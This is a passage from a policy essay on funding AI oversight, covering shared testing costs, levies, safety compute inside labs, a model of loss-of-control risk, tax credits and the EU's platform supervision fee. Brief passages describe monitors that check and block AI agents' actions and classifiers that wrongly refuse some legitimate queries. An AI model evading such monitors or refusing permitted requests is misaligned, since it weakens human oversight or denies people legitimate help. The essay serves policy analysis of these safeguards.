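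The oversight budget is small whether developers absorb it or pass it on to customers. If the six developers sold $100 billion of services a year and passed on the entire high-case budget, a $100 bill would rise by 14 cents. Some customers would be abroad, so even a national levy would fall partly on people in other countries. Who ultimately pays matters much more for a large tax meant to discourage risky work.

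### Dividing a shared cost among developers

Developers that jointly owe a sum still have to divide it. In 1973, Littlechild and Owen proposed a method for dividing the cost of a runway, a problem game theorists call the airport game. Small planes need only a short runway, so they help pay only for that part. Larger planes also help pay for the extensions they need.

Suppose that developers A, B and C share a testing body. A's models need only basic tests, which cost $6 million a year. B's models also need tests for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, which would bring the total to $15 million. C's models need all of these tests as well as reviewers inside the company and a secure facility, which would bring the total to $33 million. The method divides the $33 million in three steps:

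- All three developers need the basic tests, so each pays $2 million of the first $6 million.
- B and C both need the next $9 million of work, so each pays $4.5 million of it.
- Only C needs the remaining $18 million of work, so it pays for all of it.

A therefore pays $2 million, B pays $6.5 million and C pays $24.5 million. These amounts are the developers' Shapley values. A developer's Shapley value is the amount it adds to the bill when it joins, averaged over every possible order of joining. In two of the six orders, C joins first and adds $33 million. In one, it joins after A alone and adds $27 million. In the other three, it adds $18 million because B has already joined. C's average is $24.5 million.

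The table compares this with equal shares and with shares in proportion to revenue. It assumes that B has a popular product and C spends heavily on research but sells less.

| Developer and annual revenue | Cost of its tests if it bought them alone | Airport method | Equal shares | Revenue shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, $2 billion | $6 million | $2 million | $11 million | $2 million |
| B, $20 billion | $15 million | $6.5 million | $11 million | $20 million |
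| C, $11 billion | $33 million | $24.5 million | $11 million | $11 million |

With equal shares, A pays $11 million for tests it could buy alone for $6 million. With revenue shares, B pays $20 million for tests it could buy alone for $15 million. Either way, A and B together pay $22 million when they could set up their own body for $15 million, and C pays $11 million although the tests only it needs cost $18 million. Under the airport method, no developer or pair of developers could save money by leaving, which makes the method attractive for a voluntary fund.

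Revenue shares are easier to administer because auditors already check companies' revenue. They also reflect ability to pay. Those advantages may matter more for a compulsory levy, which companies cannot leave.

The airport method's biggest weakness here is that airlines want the runway they need, whereas a developer may prefer less scrutiny. C would save $18 million a year if it could persuade the testing body that its models were no more dangerous than B's. Somebody independent of the developers would therefore have to decide which tests each model needs.

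The number of releases could also affect each developer's share. Littlechild and Owen split costs according to the number of landings, so an airline that landed more often paid more. If A, B and C released one, two and three major models a year and the body split its costs by release, A would pay $1 million, B $5.6 million and C $26.4 million. That seems fairer if most of the body's work comes from releases, but it would also give developers a reason to combine several changes into one big release.

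### How much should taxpayers pay?

The airport method divides the developers' share of the total among them, but it does not determine how large that share should be. One argument for a public contribution is that the public receives much of the benefit, as in the monitoring example. Ramakrishnan also argues that risky activity can have benefits the developer does not capture. If developers had to pay for all the harm they caused others but received nothing for, say, medical discoveries others made with their models, they might do too little useful work.

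People also favour public money because it protects evaluators' independence from the developers they review. This argument is about who controls the money, and developers could still bear the cost. A government could collect a compulsory levy from developers and pay evaluators from it, so that no developer could punish a critical report by withholding its fee. Ordinary taxpayer funding can be unstable because legislatures set it annually and political priorities can shift. Faivre and Cen see a tax on the AI sector as a steadier source.

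The main argument against using general taxes is that they subsidise the risky activity. If taxpayers buy the tests a model needs, the model's price leaves out part of the cost of making it acceptably safe, and the developer sells more than it otherwise would. This effect is tiny for a budget that amounts to 14 cents on a $100 bill, but it would be more serious if the public also paid for lab overhead. Using taxes also raises a fairness objection at any scale, because people who never use AI would be covering companies' costs of protecting the public from their products.

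Developers could reasonably pay for work that their own models make necessary, including tests, reviews and hosting reviewers. Taxpayers could pay for work that a government would want whichever companies led the industry, such as building its own technical expertise and negotiating with other states. Both could contribute to shared monitoring, with developers paying at least as much as they gain from it and taxpayers covering the rest until a law makes developers pay more.

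### Small developers and barriers to entry

Charging developers can protect the largest of them from competition. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit, such as by keeping out new companies. Faivre and Cen warn that AI companies may similarly win tax exemptions that protect established firms and shift costs to smaller ones, because the companies have money and technical expertise while the people who would benefit from the tax are scattered.

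A flat levy could have this effect. If it were set at $23 million a year, the high-case cost per developer, it would take 46% of the revenue of a start-up earning $50 million, but only about 0.1% of the revenue of a company earning $20 billion. The large company might welcome the levy despite having to pay it. This is the drawback of a flat levy, though it has the advantage of leaving prices unchanged.

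One reply is to exempt companies below a threshold. California's proposed SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and lawmakers later added a minimum training cost of $100 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that such thresholds soon become outdated. In the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that could beat many leading models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Companies can also dispute what counts as training, such as failed runs or the computing power used to generate training data.

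Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead base coverage on the company, using a measure such as its annual spending on AI research and development. This approach also seems better suited to a levy, because it would exempt most start-ups but include a well-funded developer that had not yet sold anything.

Any sharp threshold gives companies a reason to stay just below it. If a $5 million fee applied to every company that spent at least $500 million a year on AI research, a company at $499 million would owe $5 million for spending $1 million more. To avoid the fee, it might delay a project or split in two. A sliding scale, such as a fee of 1% on spending above $500 million, removes the jump. A company that spent $501 million would owe $10,000, and one that spent $1 billion would owe $5 million. The law would also need to count related companies together, or each could claim its own $500 million allowance.

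A levy on research spending would also make safety research more expensive. Exempting safety research would avoid this only if someone could distinguish it from capability work, and companies would have a reason to label capability work as safety research.

It is harder to decide what open-weight developers should pay. They publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can run or adapt the models without paying the developer. Some of these developers belong to large companies that earn money in other ways, but others may have little revenue as a result. A levy on revenue would collect almost nothing from the latter, even though they can't recall a dangerous model once others have copied it.

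A charge on computing power would reach developers at the training stage, even if they never sold anything. At 10 cents per chip-hour, a training run of 50 million chip-hours would bring in $5 million. Businesses that later ran the model on rented chips would also pay. Faivre and Cen point out that a tax on tokens or paid access would miss the training of new models. They also say that the main way for large companies to avoid a tax on purchases of computing power is to build their own data centres, so the charge would have to cover owned chips as well as rented ones. Companies could still move training to another country. The charge would also need a free allowance to exempt universities and small firms.

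Computing power is an imperfect measure of danger, as o1-mini showed, but its errors do less damage in a levy than in a rule about which models need testing. Missing a small, capable model means a levy raises less money, whereas in a testing rule it could leave a danger undiscovered. Lawmakers should therefore separate the duty to undergo tests from the duty to pay for them, so that a developer that gets a discount still has its models tested.

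Whether others can cover the discount depends on who receives it. If A in the airport example could not pay its $2 million, B and C could each pay $1 million more and still save money by sharing. If C had no revenue, A and B would have to pay another $24.5 million, including $18 million for work that their own models did not need. Taxpayers would have to pay for C's tests instead, or C would have to raise the money before it could release its model.

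## Paying for safety work inside AI companies

The levies and shared bills discussed so far pay for work by outsiders, but most of a developer's safety costs are for its own staff, chips and time. These costs are hard to see from outside. Anthropic did not disclose its spending on safety research in its draft prospectus for selling shares to the public, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. The company did warn investors in the prospectus that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and researchers.

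### The parts of lab overhead

| Part | What the developer pays for | How it helps the product |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers | Salaries | Some of their work makes models more reliable |
| Safety compute | Chips for experiments, tests and safety training | Well-behaved models are easier to sell |
| Safeguards on every query | Chips that run extra checks | They prevent scandals, but wrongful refusals annoy customers |
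| Delayed releases | Sales postponed or lost to rivals | The extra time may reveal ordinary faults |
| Compliance | Lawyers, records and reports | It reassures business customers |
| Outside reviewers | Employees' time, equipment and access | Customers may trust the developer's safety claims more |

The best recent figure for safety compute comes from Anthropic. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that in a sample week in July 2026, about 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research went to safety, and that the share was 12% for research carried out by AI itself. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes these as shares of the company's computing resources, but they leave out the chips that serve customers.

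Even 6% is a lot of money. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). If 60% of that went to research and the July week was typical, safety compute cost about $320 million in six months. By comparison, the high-case budget for outside oversight was $23 million per developer per year. The share may also understate Anthropic's effort, because safety research usually needs less computing power than training a leading model. Anthropic made this point itself, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report.

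Safeguards that run with every query have become much cheaper. Anthropic uses classifiers, smaller models that check conversations for dangerous requests such as help with weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains how to estimate their cost by counting the tokens each classifier reads and writes, pricing them at Anthropic's public rates for a model of that size, and comparing the total with the cost of the answer. The newer system described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) checks every exchange using very little compute and has a larger classifier as a second stage.

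The newer system's compute overhead is 3.5% of the previous generation's. If the old classifiers added 20% to the cost of an answer, the new ones would add about 0.7%. The system refuses one query in 2,000 in ordinary use, and some of those refusals presumably turn away legitimate customers.

Developers now also have to monitor their own AI agents. In August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time. One system checks each action before an agent takes it, and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month. Another reviews the records afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week, of which some 50 go to a human reviewer, according to IT之家. So most of the cost of this monitoring is probably computing power, and the cost will grow with the number of agents.

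Delay may cost more than any of this. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes how OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. It used the time to tighten security and run more safety tests. The testers still couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Anthropic has also delayed training a powerful model over security concerns.

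Neither company has published what its delay cost, but Anthropic's revenue allows a rough estimate. It was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $2.7 billion a month. If a new model would raise revenue by 10%, each month of delay postpones about $270 million in sales. The developer would lose less than that, because it can make some of those sales later and use the idle chips for other work. But if a rival releases a better model in the meantime, some customers may leave for good.

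Each developer loses less from a delay if all of them observe it. Holding American models back would also slow Chinese developers, who learn from them. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that an extra six-month wait could deprive them of about six months of new models to learn from, so the gap between the countries might not change much. But competitors who agree to wait may break US antitrust law. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat such an agreement as a conspiracy to restrict output, and that existing legal exemptions give only partial protection.

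Compliance work and hosting outside reviewers are probably much cheaper. If six reviewers each took up two days of employees' time a week, the developer would lose the equivalent of 2.4 full-time staff, or $1.2 million a year at $500,000 each. A compliance team of 20 would cost $10 million a year at the same rate. These costs matter more to small developers, because writing a safety policy takes about as much work in a small company as in a large one.

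### Taking computing power from customers or from research

A developer with enough money can hire more safety researchers, but it orders most of its chips years ahead, so for the next year or so, more compute for safety has to come from some other use. Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, asks in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* whether it should come from serving customers or from capability research, the work of making models more powerful.

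The model covers a dangerous period of AI development. It starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. At full speed, this takes 18 months. A developer divides its computing power between capability research (x), safety research (s) and customers (i):

x + s + i = 1

In the baseline, x is 50%, s is 5% and i is 45%.

Capability F rises from 0 at the start of the period to 1 at the end. Its speed depends on the computing power that goes to research:

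speed of progress = φ(F) · √(x · K)

K is the developer's total computing power, which doubles every six months. The factor φ(F) rises tenfold over the period because better models do research faster. Because of the square root, halving the research share slows progress to 71% of its former speed. Since K keeps growing, the developer would still finish in month 22, only four months late.

Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which reduces all later danger:

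growth of S per month = 0.086 · [½ + ½ · √(s / 5%)]

At the baseline safety share of 5%, about eight months of this learning halves the danger from then on. Half of the learning happens without dedicated computing power, for example by studying models already in use. The other half depends on dedicated computing power but has diminishing returns, so doubling the safety share to 10% speeds up learning by only a fifth.

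The danger is that people permanently lose control of AI. Its chance each month is roughly

[h(F) + k(F) · speed of progress] · e^(−S)

The term h(F) is the risk from having a model of capability F around for another month, and k(F) is the risk from each step up in capability, however long the step takes. Slower research adds months of exposure to h, but it also gives safety knowledge more time to grow before the most dangerous models arrive. Gan sets these terms so that the total chance of catastrophe is 75% if research runs at full speed.

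Customers' benefit rises with the quality of the model and with the square root of the computing power they get, so each further cut in computing power hurts them more than the last. A regulator tries to minimize the chance of catastrophe within two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the 18 months, and no stage of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, in case a rival overtakes the developer.

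If customers give up a constant share of computing power, this budget raises the share for safety from 5% to 14.8% and cuts the share for customers from 45% to 35.2%. Capability research keeps its 50% throughout, so new capabilities aren't delayed. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. It falls further, to 51%, if customers make the same total sacrifice but mostly at the beginning. Safety then gets more than a third of computing power at first, and its share drops back to 5% halfway through. Starting early helps because safety knowledge protects people for longer, and customers lose less when models are weaker and there are fewer chips.

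### Why the cheaper source depends on what happens at the end

Taking the same computing power from capability research would reduce the danger by 25% more per percentage point, because knowledge would have more time to grow. But customers would also lose, because they would wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research frees up when development finishes.

How much that second loss matters depends on whether customers could use those chips. Gan compares two cases. In one, customers get 95% of computing power as soon as development finishes. In the other, they can never use more than the 45% they started with, perhaps because the developer built the rest of its chips for training.

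| Cost to customers of moving one percentage point to safety | Customers can use 95% afterwards | Customers can use only 45% afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Taken from customers | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Taken from capability research | 0.66 | 0.37 |

Losses are measured in the units of Gan's index of customer services. In the 95% case, taking from research causes about 70% more loss than taking from customers but reduces the danger by only 25% more, so taking from customers causes less loss for the same reduction in danger. In the 45% case, taking from research causes slightly less loss and reduces the danger more.

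Extra safety compute should come from customers if they could use more than 63.5% of the developer's computing power once development finished. If they could use less, some should come from capability research. This threshold applies only to the baseline, with its 11.5% budget. With a budget of about 30% or more, customers have already given up so much compute that research becomes the better source in both cases.

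Anthropic's accounts also suggest that research is the better place to find computing power for safety work. At most 27% of the company's spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 went to serving paying customers, so at least 73% went elsewhere. In Gan's model, once research takes more than about 64%, taking computing power from research sets a developer back less than taking it from customers, however much customers could use later. This is because a developer already doing that much research hardly slows down when research's share falls by one percentage point.

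This is some evidence, but the 73% also includes free users, the company's internal use of its models and some safety work, so the share for capability research could be below 64%. Estimates for OpenAI were about three quarters in 2024 and half in 2025. A rule based on the model might therefore take computing power from research at one developer and from customers at another, and this could change the next year.

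In the baseline, acting early matters more than choosing the right source. Even when customers can use only 45%, letting the regulator cut research as well lowers the chance of catastrophe by just one percentage point, from 51% to 50%. The choice matters much more for a developer that resembles Anthropic, with a research share of 65%. For that developer, cutting research as well lowers the chance of catastrophe by 8.5 points if customers can never use more than their initial share.

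### How much weight the model can bear

The 75% is an assumption that Gan took from *How to pace the US frontier*, where the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, offered it "for the sake of example". The group also guessed that a strict safety regime could reduce the risk to about 40%. Gan treated that reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start and used it to work out how productive safety research is.

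The starting probability of catastrophe has little effect on which source is cheaper. If it is 25% instead of 75%, spending customers' computing power early lowers it to 14%, and the 63.5% threshold stays the same. Whether the spending is worthwhile depends far more on how productive safety research is. If research is a quarter as productive and the models are inherently just as dangerous, the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 98%, and moving a constant share from customers to safety reduces it only to 97%. Nobody has measured this productivity, so the fall from 75% to 51% is best read as what would happen if safety research worked as well as the AI Futures Project hopes.

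The answer can reverse depending on the model's formula for the value of customer services. Taking resources from research loses less value in both of the table's cases if the benefit to customers levels off faster than the square root implies, while taking them from customers loses less in both if it levels off more slowly.

The model also has only one developer, with no aims of its own, and one regulator that can see and control how the developer uses every chip. Rivals are represented only by the 12-month limit. The model assumes that the danger ends when development does, which seems optimistic. Because Gan measures services rather than money, the model can't show whether customers, shareholders or employees would end up paying, which depends on how prices adjust.

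### Pledges and minimum shares

The best-known promise of safety compute is OpenAI's July 2023 pledge to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team working on "superalignment", the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Haykel recounts in *AI Security Tax Incentives* that less than a year later OpenAI disbanded the team and both of its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that "sometimes we were struggling for compute".

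Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge, it would soon have meant little, because it was for 20% of the chips OpenAI had in 2023. If a developer's computing power doubles every year, 20% of what it has today will be only 2.5% of what it has in three years. A lasting pledge has to be a share of whatever computing power the developer has at the time, and someone outside the company has to be able to check that the developer is keeping it.

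Competition weakens other voluntary promises too. According to Rodriguez, OpenAI added a clause to its safety policy in 2025 that lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections. A critic quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* points out that Anthropic's latest policy drops its earlier commitment to slow down or stop on its own when it can't show that the risk is acceptable. The White House accord of September 2026 doesn't specify an amount of compute for safety work.

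In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. A third is more than five times Anthropic's 6%, but the 6% is a share of computing alone, and a budget also includes salaries. Suppose a developer spends $8 billion on research computing and $2 billion on researchers, and safety gets 6% of the computing and 30% of the salaries. Safety then receives $1.08 billion, or 11% of the budget. The developer would still have to triple its safety spending to reach a third, but if a law didn't specify whether to measure computing or the whole budget, the developer could report whichever share looked better.

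The AI Futures Project proposes that the government enforce minimum shares for how AI developers use their computing power. In one example, at least 70% would go to outside customers and at least 25% to safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. The group suggests starting with a safety minimum of about 5%, low enough to be tolerable even if developers in effect used all of it for capability research, and raising it once the rules worked. Developers could also meet the minimum by donating computing power to safety nonprofits.

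Gan's formula for the speed of progress suggests that the full version, which cuts capability research from 50% to 5%, would move the end of development from month 18 to month 33. The AI Futures Project assumes that some of the safety work would also improve capabilities, with an effect equivalent to another 5% for capability research. Development would then end in month 28. The proposal is therefore mainly a way to slow AI down, and whether the delay stays within Gan's 12-month limit depends on how much the safety work speeds up capability research.

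A small safety minimum would delay a developer much less than a large one. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that ten times as much computing power gives a lead of one to two years. If the relationship is steady, a developer that loses 10% of its computing power falls behind by two to five weeks. Gan's formula gives a similar result, about two and a half weeks, when research falls from 50% to 45%. A delay of a few weeks is acceptable if it shows whether such a rule can work, so it makes sense to try a small minimum before imposing a large one.

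A government could also wait for a warning sign before it acts. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose that it define in advance when AI-run research becomes dangerous, and that it give developers incentives to move resources from the riskiest work to safety only once research reaches that point. This would cost almost nothing if the danger never arrived, but the government would need to have the measurements and auditors ready beforehand.

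### Tax credits

A tax credit pays for part of a developer's safety work without setting how much the developer must do. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed a 25% credit for safety and security research. Haykel gives the example of a developer with $1 billion in pre-tax income that spends $40 million on qualifying research. Its credit would be $10 million.

The value of the $10 million depends on how the tax break is drafted. A true credit would cut the company's tax bill by $10 million. In Haykel's example, however, the company can treat $10 million of its income as tax-exempt, which saves it only $2.1 million at the US federal corporate rate of 21%, or about 5% of what it spent on the research. A saving this small is unlikely to change many decisions.

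To claim the credit, a developer would have to spend more on safety than it did the year before, so that taxpayers don't pay for existing work. But the example applies the 25% to the full $40 million. If the company had spent $39 million the previous year, the government would give up as much as $10 million to get $1 million of extra research. Paying 25% of only the increase would cost the government $250,000. However, each increase would raise the amount the developer had to exceed the next year, so it might hold back spending now to earn more credit later.

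Companies that make no profit pay little or no income tax, so an ordinary tax credit is useless to them. Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026. Haykel suggests the government could pay such companies the credit in cash or let them sell it. Either option would help young developers, but the credit would then be more like a grant and should probably have a spending cap.

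*Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (Arbel, 2025) proposes a tax credit for research and another for customers who buy AI products certified as meeting a safety standard, similar to the incentives some governments offer for efficient appliances. The customer credit could make safer products cheaper, but it would do little about dangers that arise inside a developer before it has a product to sell. The research credit would not cover delayed releases, which may be the largest cost.

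A credit is easier to pass than a minimum share, but it costs taxpayers more. It also leaves the decision to companies that gain only part of the benefit from safety. A developer that values another $100 million of safety research at $50 million will not do the work for a 25% credit, even if the research is worth $1 billion to everyone else.

### Telling safety research from capability research

All these schemes need a definition of safety research, and developers have a reason to stretch it to cover capability work. Haykel's credit would cover eight broad areas, including fairness, data privacy and research on how people work with AI, which would give developers many ways to do this.

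The result can depend more on the definition than on the work. Suppose a developer divides 100 units of research computing as follows:

- 4 units go to work that only improves safety.
- 6 units go to work that mainly improves safety but also makes models more capable.
- 10 units go to work that improves both equally.
- 80 units go to work that only makes models more capable.

Anthropic counted work that served both aims equally as capability research, so by its method this developer's safety share would be about 10%. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a stricter test that excludes anything that makes models more capable, which would put the share at 4%. A tax credit for any project with a safety purpose could pay for 20%. A law that required a 10% share without choosing between these definitions would leave it largely unclear how much safety work a developer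 had to do.

Record-keeping is the next obstacle. Anthropic based its 6% on staff's best efforts to label one week of work, and it manages its computing power as a single pool rather than project by project. Dean and Larsen propose that developers log every job with its owner, chips, hours, code and data. People and AI systems would classify the jobs, and the developer would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. It would also describe about 30 projects, chosen at random from those it had classed as not improving capabilities. An outside auditor would check the results.

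They argue that thorough auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if developers tried to cheat. If that means 6% of all computing power, auditors could enforce a 25% minimum but not a 5% one, because a developer could do no safety research and stay within the margin of error. This is a problem for the plan to start small, although a small pilot could still show auditors where companies try to cheat.

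The AI Futures Project tries to avoid the question by proposing that developers be required to publish the code and results from their safety compute. A developer could still use that compute for capability research, but it would pay for the whole project and share the benefit with its rivals. Auditors would mainly have to check that developers had published the work. But developers would keep their best models and methods out of research they had to publish, and safety work on older systems may be less useful. The group would also allow some secrets, such as a model's design, so auditors would still have to judge at least some cases.

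Gan's results suggest that this auditing is worth paying for. He tested rules that a regulator had to commit to before knowing how productive safety research would be. This uncertainty barely affected which rule was best, as long as safety work didn't also speed up capabilities. When it did, the rule chosen in advance left the chance of catastrophe up to 5.9 percentage points higher than a better-informed regulator could have achieved with the same 11.5% budget. So an auditor who can tell whether a project makes models more capable may be more valuable than one who can predict how much it will improve safety.

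Even an accurately measured share shows only what a developer spends. A company could meet a minimum by running pointless experiments, or fall short because it had become more efficient. Anthropic's newer classifiers resist attacks better than its old ones and use a small fraction of the computing power, so under a rule that counted safeguards toward the minimum, that improvement would count as a cut in safety. For work with a clear result, such as blocking dangerous requests, it is better to set a standard and let developers meet it as cheaply as they can. Minimum shares and tax credits make more sense for open-ended research, where nobody can yet say what the result should be.

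## Raising public money through taxes and developer fees

Tax credits and minimum shares affect how developers spend their own money, but a public body that tests their models also needs funding. A government can fund it through general taxes, a special tax on AI, or annual fees that charge developers for the body's costs.

| | General taxes | Tax on AI | Fee that recovers costs |
|---|---|---|---|
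| Stability | The legislature decides every year | Rises and falls with the industry | Follows the budget while there are enough payers |
| Independence | From developers, but not from politicians | The body gains when the industry grows | Developers may bargain over the budget |
| Ease of avoidance | One developer can do little to avoid them | Depends on what the law taxes | Low, but companies contest who must pay and how much |
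| Link to risk | None | Weak, and strongest for computing power | Depends on how the law divides the bill |

Funding an office from general taxes can make its budget uncertain. In November 2026, CAISI still didn't know its budget for fiscal 2027, and an office in that position can't safely offer permanent jobs. It also has to worry about annoying the politicians who fund it, though developers have no direct control over its budget.

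### Taxes on AI

A tax that only had to raise $100 million a year could be tiny. The table uses round, illustrative numbers for the size of each possible tax base.

| What the government taxes | Assumed size per year | Rate that raises $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' revenue from AI | $100 billion | 0.1% |
| Tokens | 50 quadrillion, sold at $2 per million | 0.2 cents per million |
| Sales of AI chips | $200 billion | 0.05% |
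| Data centres | 20,000 megawatts in use | $5,000 per megawatt |

Revenue is the easiest of these to audit, unless a company sells AI as part of something else. If an office software package costs $30 a month and includes an AI assistant, somebody has to decide how much of the $30 is AI revenue, and the company will prefer a low number. Under a token tax, a developer could cut its bill by splitting text into fewer, longer tokens, because each developer decides how its own models split text.

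Chip sales are uneven, so revenue from a tax on purchases would be too. If companies bought heavily one year and paused the next, the oversight body would be short of money while all the chips from the first year were still running. A charge on data centres in use would raise steadier revenue, because nobody can move a finished building abroad. But it would also apply to data centres that do ordinary computing unless inspectors checked what the machines were used for.

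A fixed tax rate also makes the body's income rise and fall with the industry's sales. A 0.1% revenue tax would bring in $70 million if sales fell by 30%, perhaps in the same year that struggling developers cut their safety teams. If sales tripled, it would bring in $300 million, whether or not there was three times as much work to do. The tax also gives the body an awkward incentive, because it receives more money when the companies it supervises sell more.

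Most proposals for AI taxes are meant instead to replace taxes on wages or share the industry's wealth. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that about 3% of AI companies' revenue could go to the government for redistribution. On $100 billion of revenue, that would be $3 billion, or 30 times the oversight budget. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) estimated that the US taxed labour at an effective rate of more than 25% but software and equipment at only about 5%. If AI replaces workers, a government that relies on taxing wages will lose revenue.

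That may be a good reason to tax AI, but it is little help in deciding how to fund an evaluator. An oversight charge should grow with the amount of oversight work rather than with profits, which are the right basis for a tax meant to share wealth. Combining the two would also delay a $100 million budget until there was agreement on a much larger and more contentious question.

### How the EU bills large platforms

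The EU already charges a fee of the third kind. Its 2022 Digital Services Act (DSA) puts extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises these services and charges their owners for the cost.

The rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 2.3.2023* (2023). Each year the Commission estimates what supervision will cost the following year, C, and divides it among the services:

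basic fee = C × (U × T) / (sum of U × T over all services)

U is the service's average number of monthly users in the EU, in millions, and T is the fraction of the year for which the extra duties applied to it. A provider with several large services pays for each of them, but its total fee can't exceed 0.05% of its worldwide profit in the previous financial year. If the provider belongs to a group with consolidated accounts, the limit is based on the group's profit.

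Suppose supervision costs €40 million and there are three services with different owners. The first two have 300 million and 150 million users all year, and the third has 100 million but joined halfway through. Their weights are 300, 150 and 50, so they owe €24 million, €12 million and €4 million.

If the first owner made a loss, its cap is zero, so it pays nothing and the other two cover its €24 million in proportion to their weights. The second owner's bill rises to €30 million and the third's to €10 million. If the second owner's profit was €40 billion, its cap is €20 million, and the remaining €10 million moves to the third owner, which then owes €20 million for a service with 100 million users. Under the regulation, this step repeats until the whole sum is allocated, but there is no provision for what happens if every owner reaches its cap.

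The Commission chose group profit partly because government experts had pointed out that the profit from a single service is hard to calculate. A group's accounts are also already audited, and a company can't lower its cap by moving profits to a subsidiary.

Under a strict yearly timetable, the Commission publishes its cost estimate by the end of June, and companies send in their accounts by the end of August. A company that doesn't send them loses the benefit of the cap. The Commission sends out provisional bills by the end of September, and companies have two weeks to comment. They must pay the final bills by 31 December, before the year the money pays for begins.

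### What the fee has paid for

The European Commission charged platforms €58.2 million in 2024 to cover its work in 2025, Euronews (2025) reported. Its latest annual report, *overall annual costs incurred for the fulfilment of the Commission’s tasks* (2026), shows that it spent only €42.6 million of this. It hired 80 people during the year, but later than planned, and other costs were also lower than expected. For 2026 it charged €54.8 million, and every company paid on time.

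The European Commission subtracts any surplus from a later bill. Its *Overview of elements accounted for the estimation* (2026) puts the cost for 2027 at €58.5 million and deducts the €15.7 million left over from 2025, leaving €42.9 million to collect. The deduction benefits the companies paying in 2027, which may not be the ones that overpaid in 2025.

The Commission used the equivalent of about 138 full-time staff for supervision in 2025 and plans to have 270 in 2027. The 2025 staff cost an average of €153,000 each, including office costs, which is less than half of IFP's figure of $350,000 per CAISI employee. Two thirds of them were contract agents, whom the Commission pays much less than its officials. Specialists who can test advanced AI would probably cost more.

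*Closing the EU Enforcement Gap* (Zenner and Koomen, 2026) describes the EU's enforcement of its digital laws as chronically short of resources and vulnerable to political interference. The DSA fee seems to have solved the funding part of this problem. In 2025 the Commission had more fee money than it could spend, so hiring limited enforcement more than money did. But the Commission is a political institution, and the fee can't stop it from delaying a case to avoid a trade dispute.

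Taxpayers still pay for some of the work through the EU's general budget, which covered another €3.6 million in 2025 for tasks such as general guidance and support for enforcement against smaller services. This split is sensible because the largest platforms have no special responsibility to pay for supervising everyone else.

### The court cases

The fee has been challenged in court almost since it began. TikTok contested its first bill, for 2023, and the General Court ruled in its favour in *TikTok Technology Ltd v European Commission* (2025). The dispute was about how the Commission had counted users. The Commission distrusted the companies' own figures, which they had calculated in different ways, so it used data from two outside firms and attached a common counting method to each bill.

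The court accepted that the Commission could use a common method to count users, but it annulled the fee bill because the Commission should have set out that method in a delegated act. The DSA requires such an act for the detailed method of calculating the fee, which can't be calculated without counting users. The Commission must consult national experts on a delegated act, and the European Parliament and member states can object to it.

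TikTok didn't get its money back immediately because the General Court found nothing wrong with the duty to pay and worried that immediate refunds would leave the Commission unable to supervise anyone. The court kept the charge in force until the Commission fixes the problem, for at most 12 months after the judgment becomes final. It didn't rule on TikTok's objections to the profit cap or to making other companies cover a shortfall.

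The TikTok judgment and a parallel one on Meta's fee are both under appeal, and the European Commission counted 11 pending cases about the fee in March 2026. The newer cases include challenges from Google and Amazon, and the companies object to both the user counts and the use of group-wide profit, according to MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026). In November the Commission still had not adopted a regulation on counting users, according to Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act* (2026).

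The fee can depend heavily on how users are counted. Stripchat, a pornography site, reported about 31 million monthly users after removing visitors who looked at only one page. The Commission thought that its data already excluded most of those visitors and put the number at about 62 million. The higher figure took Stripchat over the 45 million threshold and would double its bill under the fee formula. Stripchat lost its challenge to the designation in October 2026.

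An AI fee based on computing power would lead to similar disputes, for example over whether failed training runs count. The DSA cases suggest that companies will keep paying during a dispute as long as the law clearly requires them to, and that a legislature should settle how to measure computing power before any company is billed.

### ChatGPT and the gap in the EU AI Act

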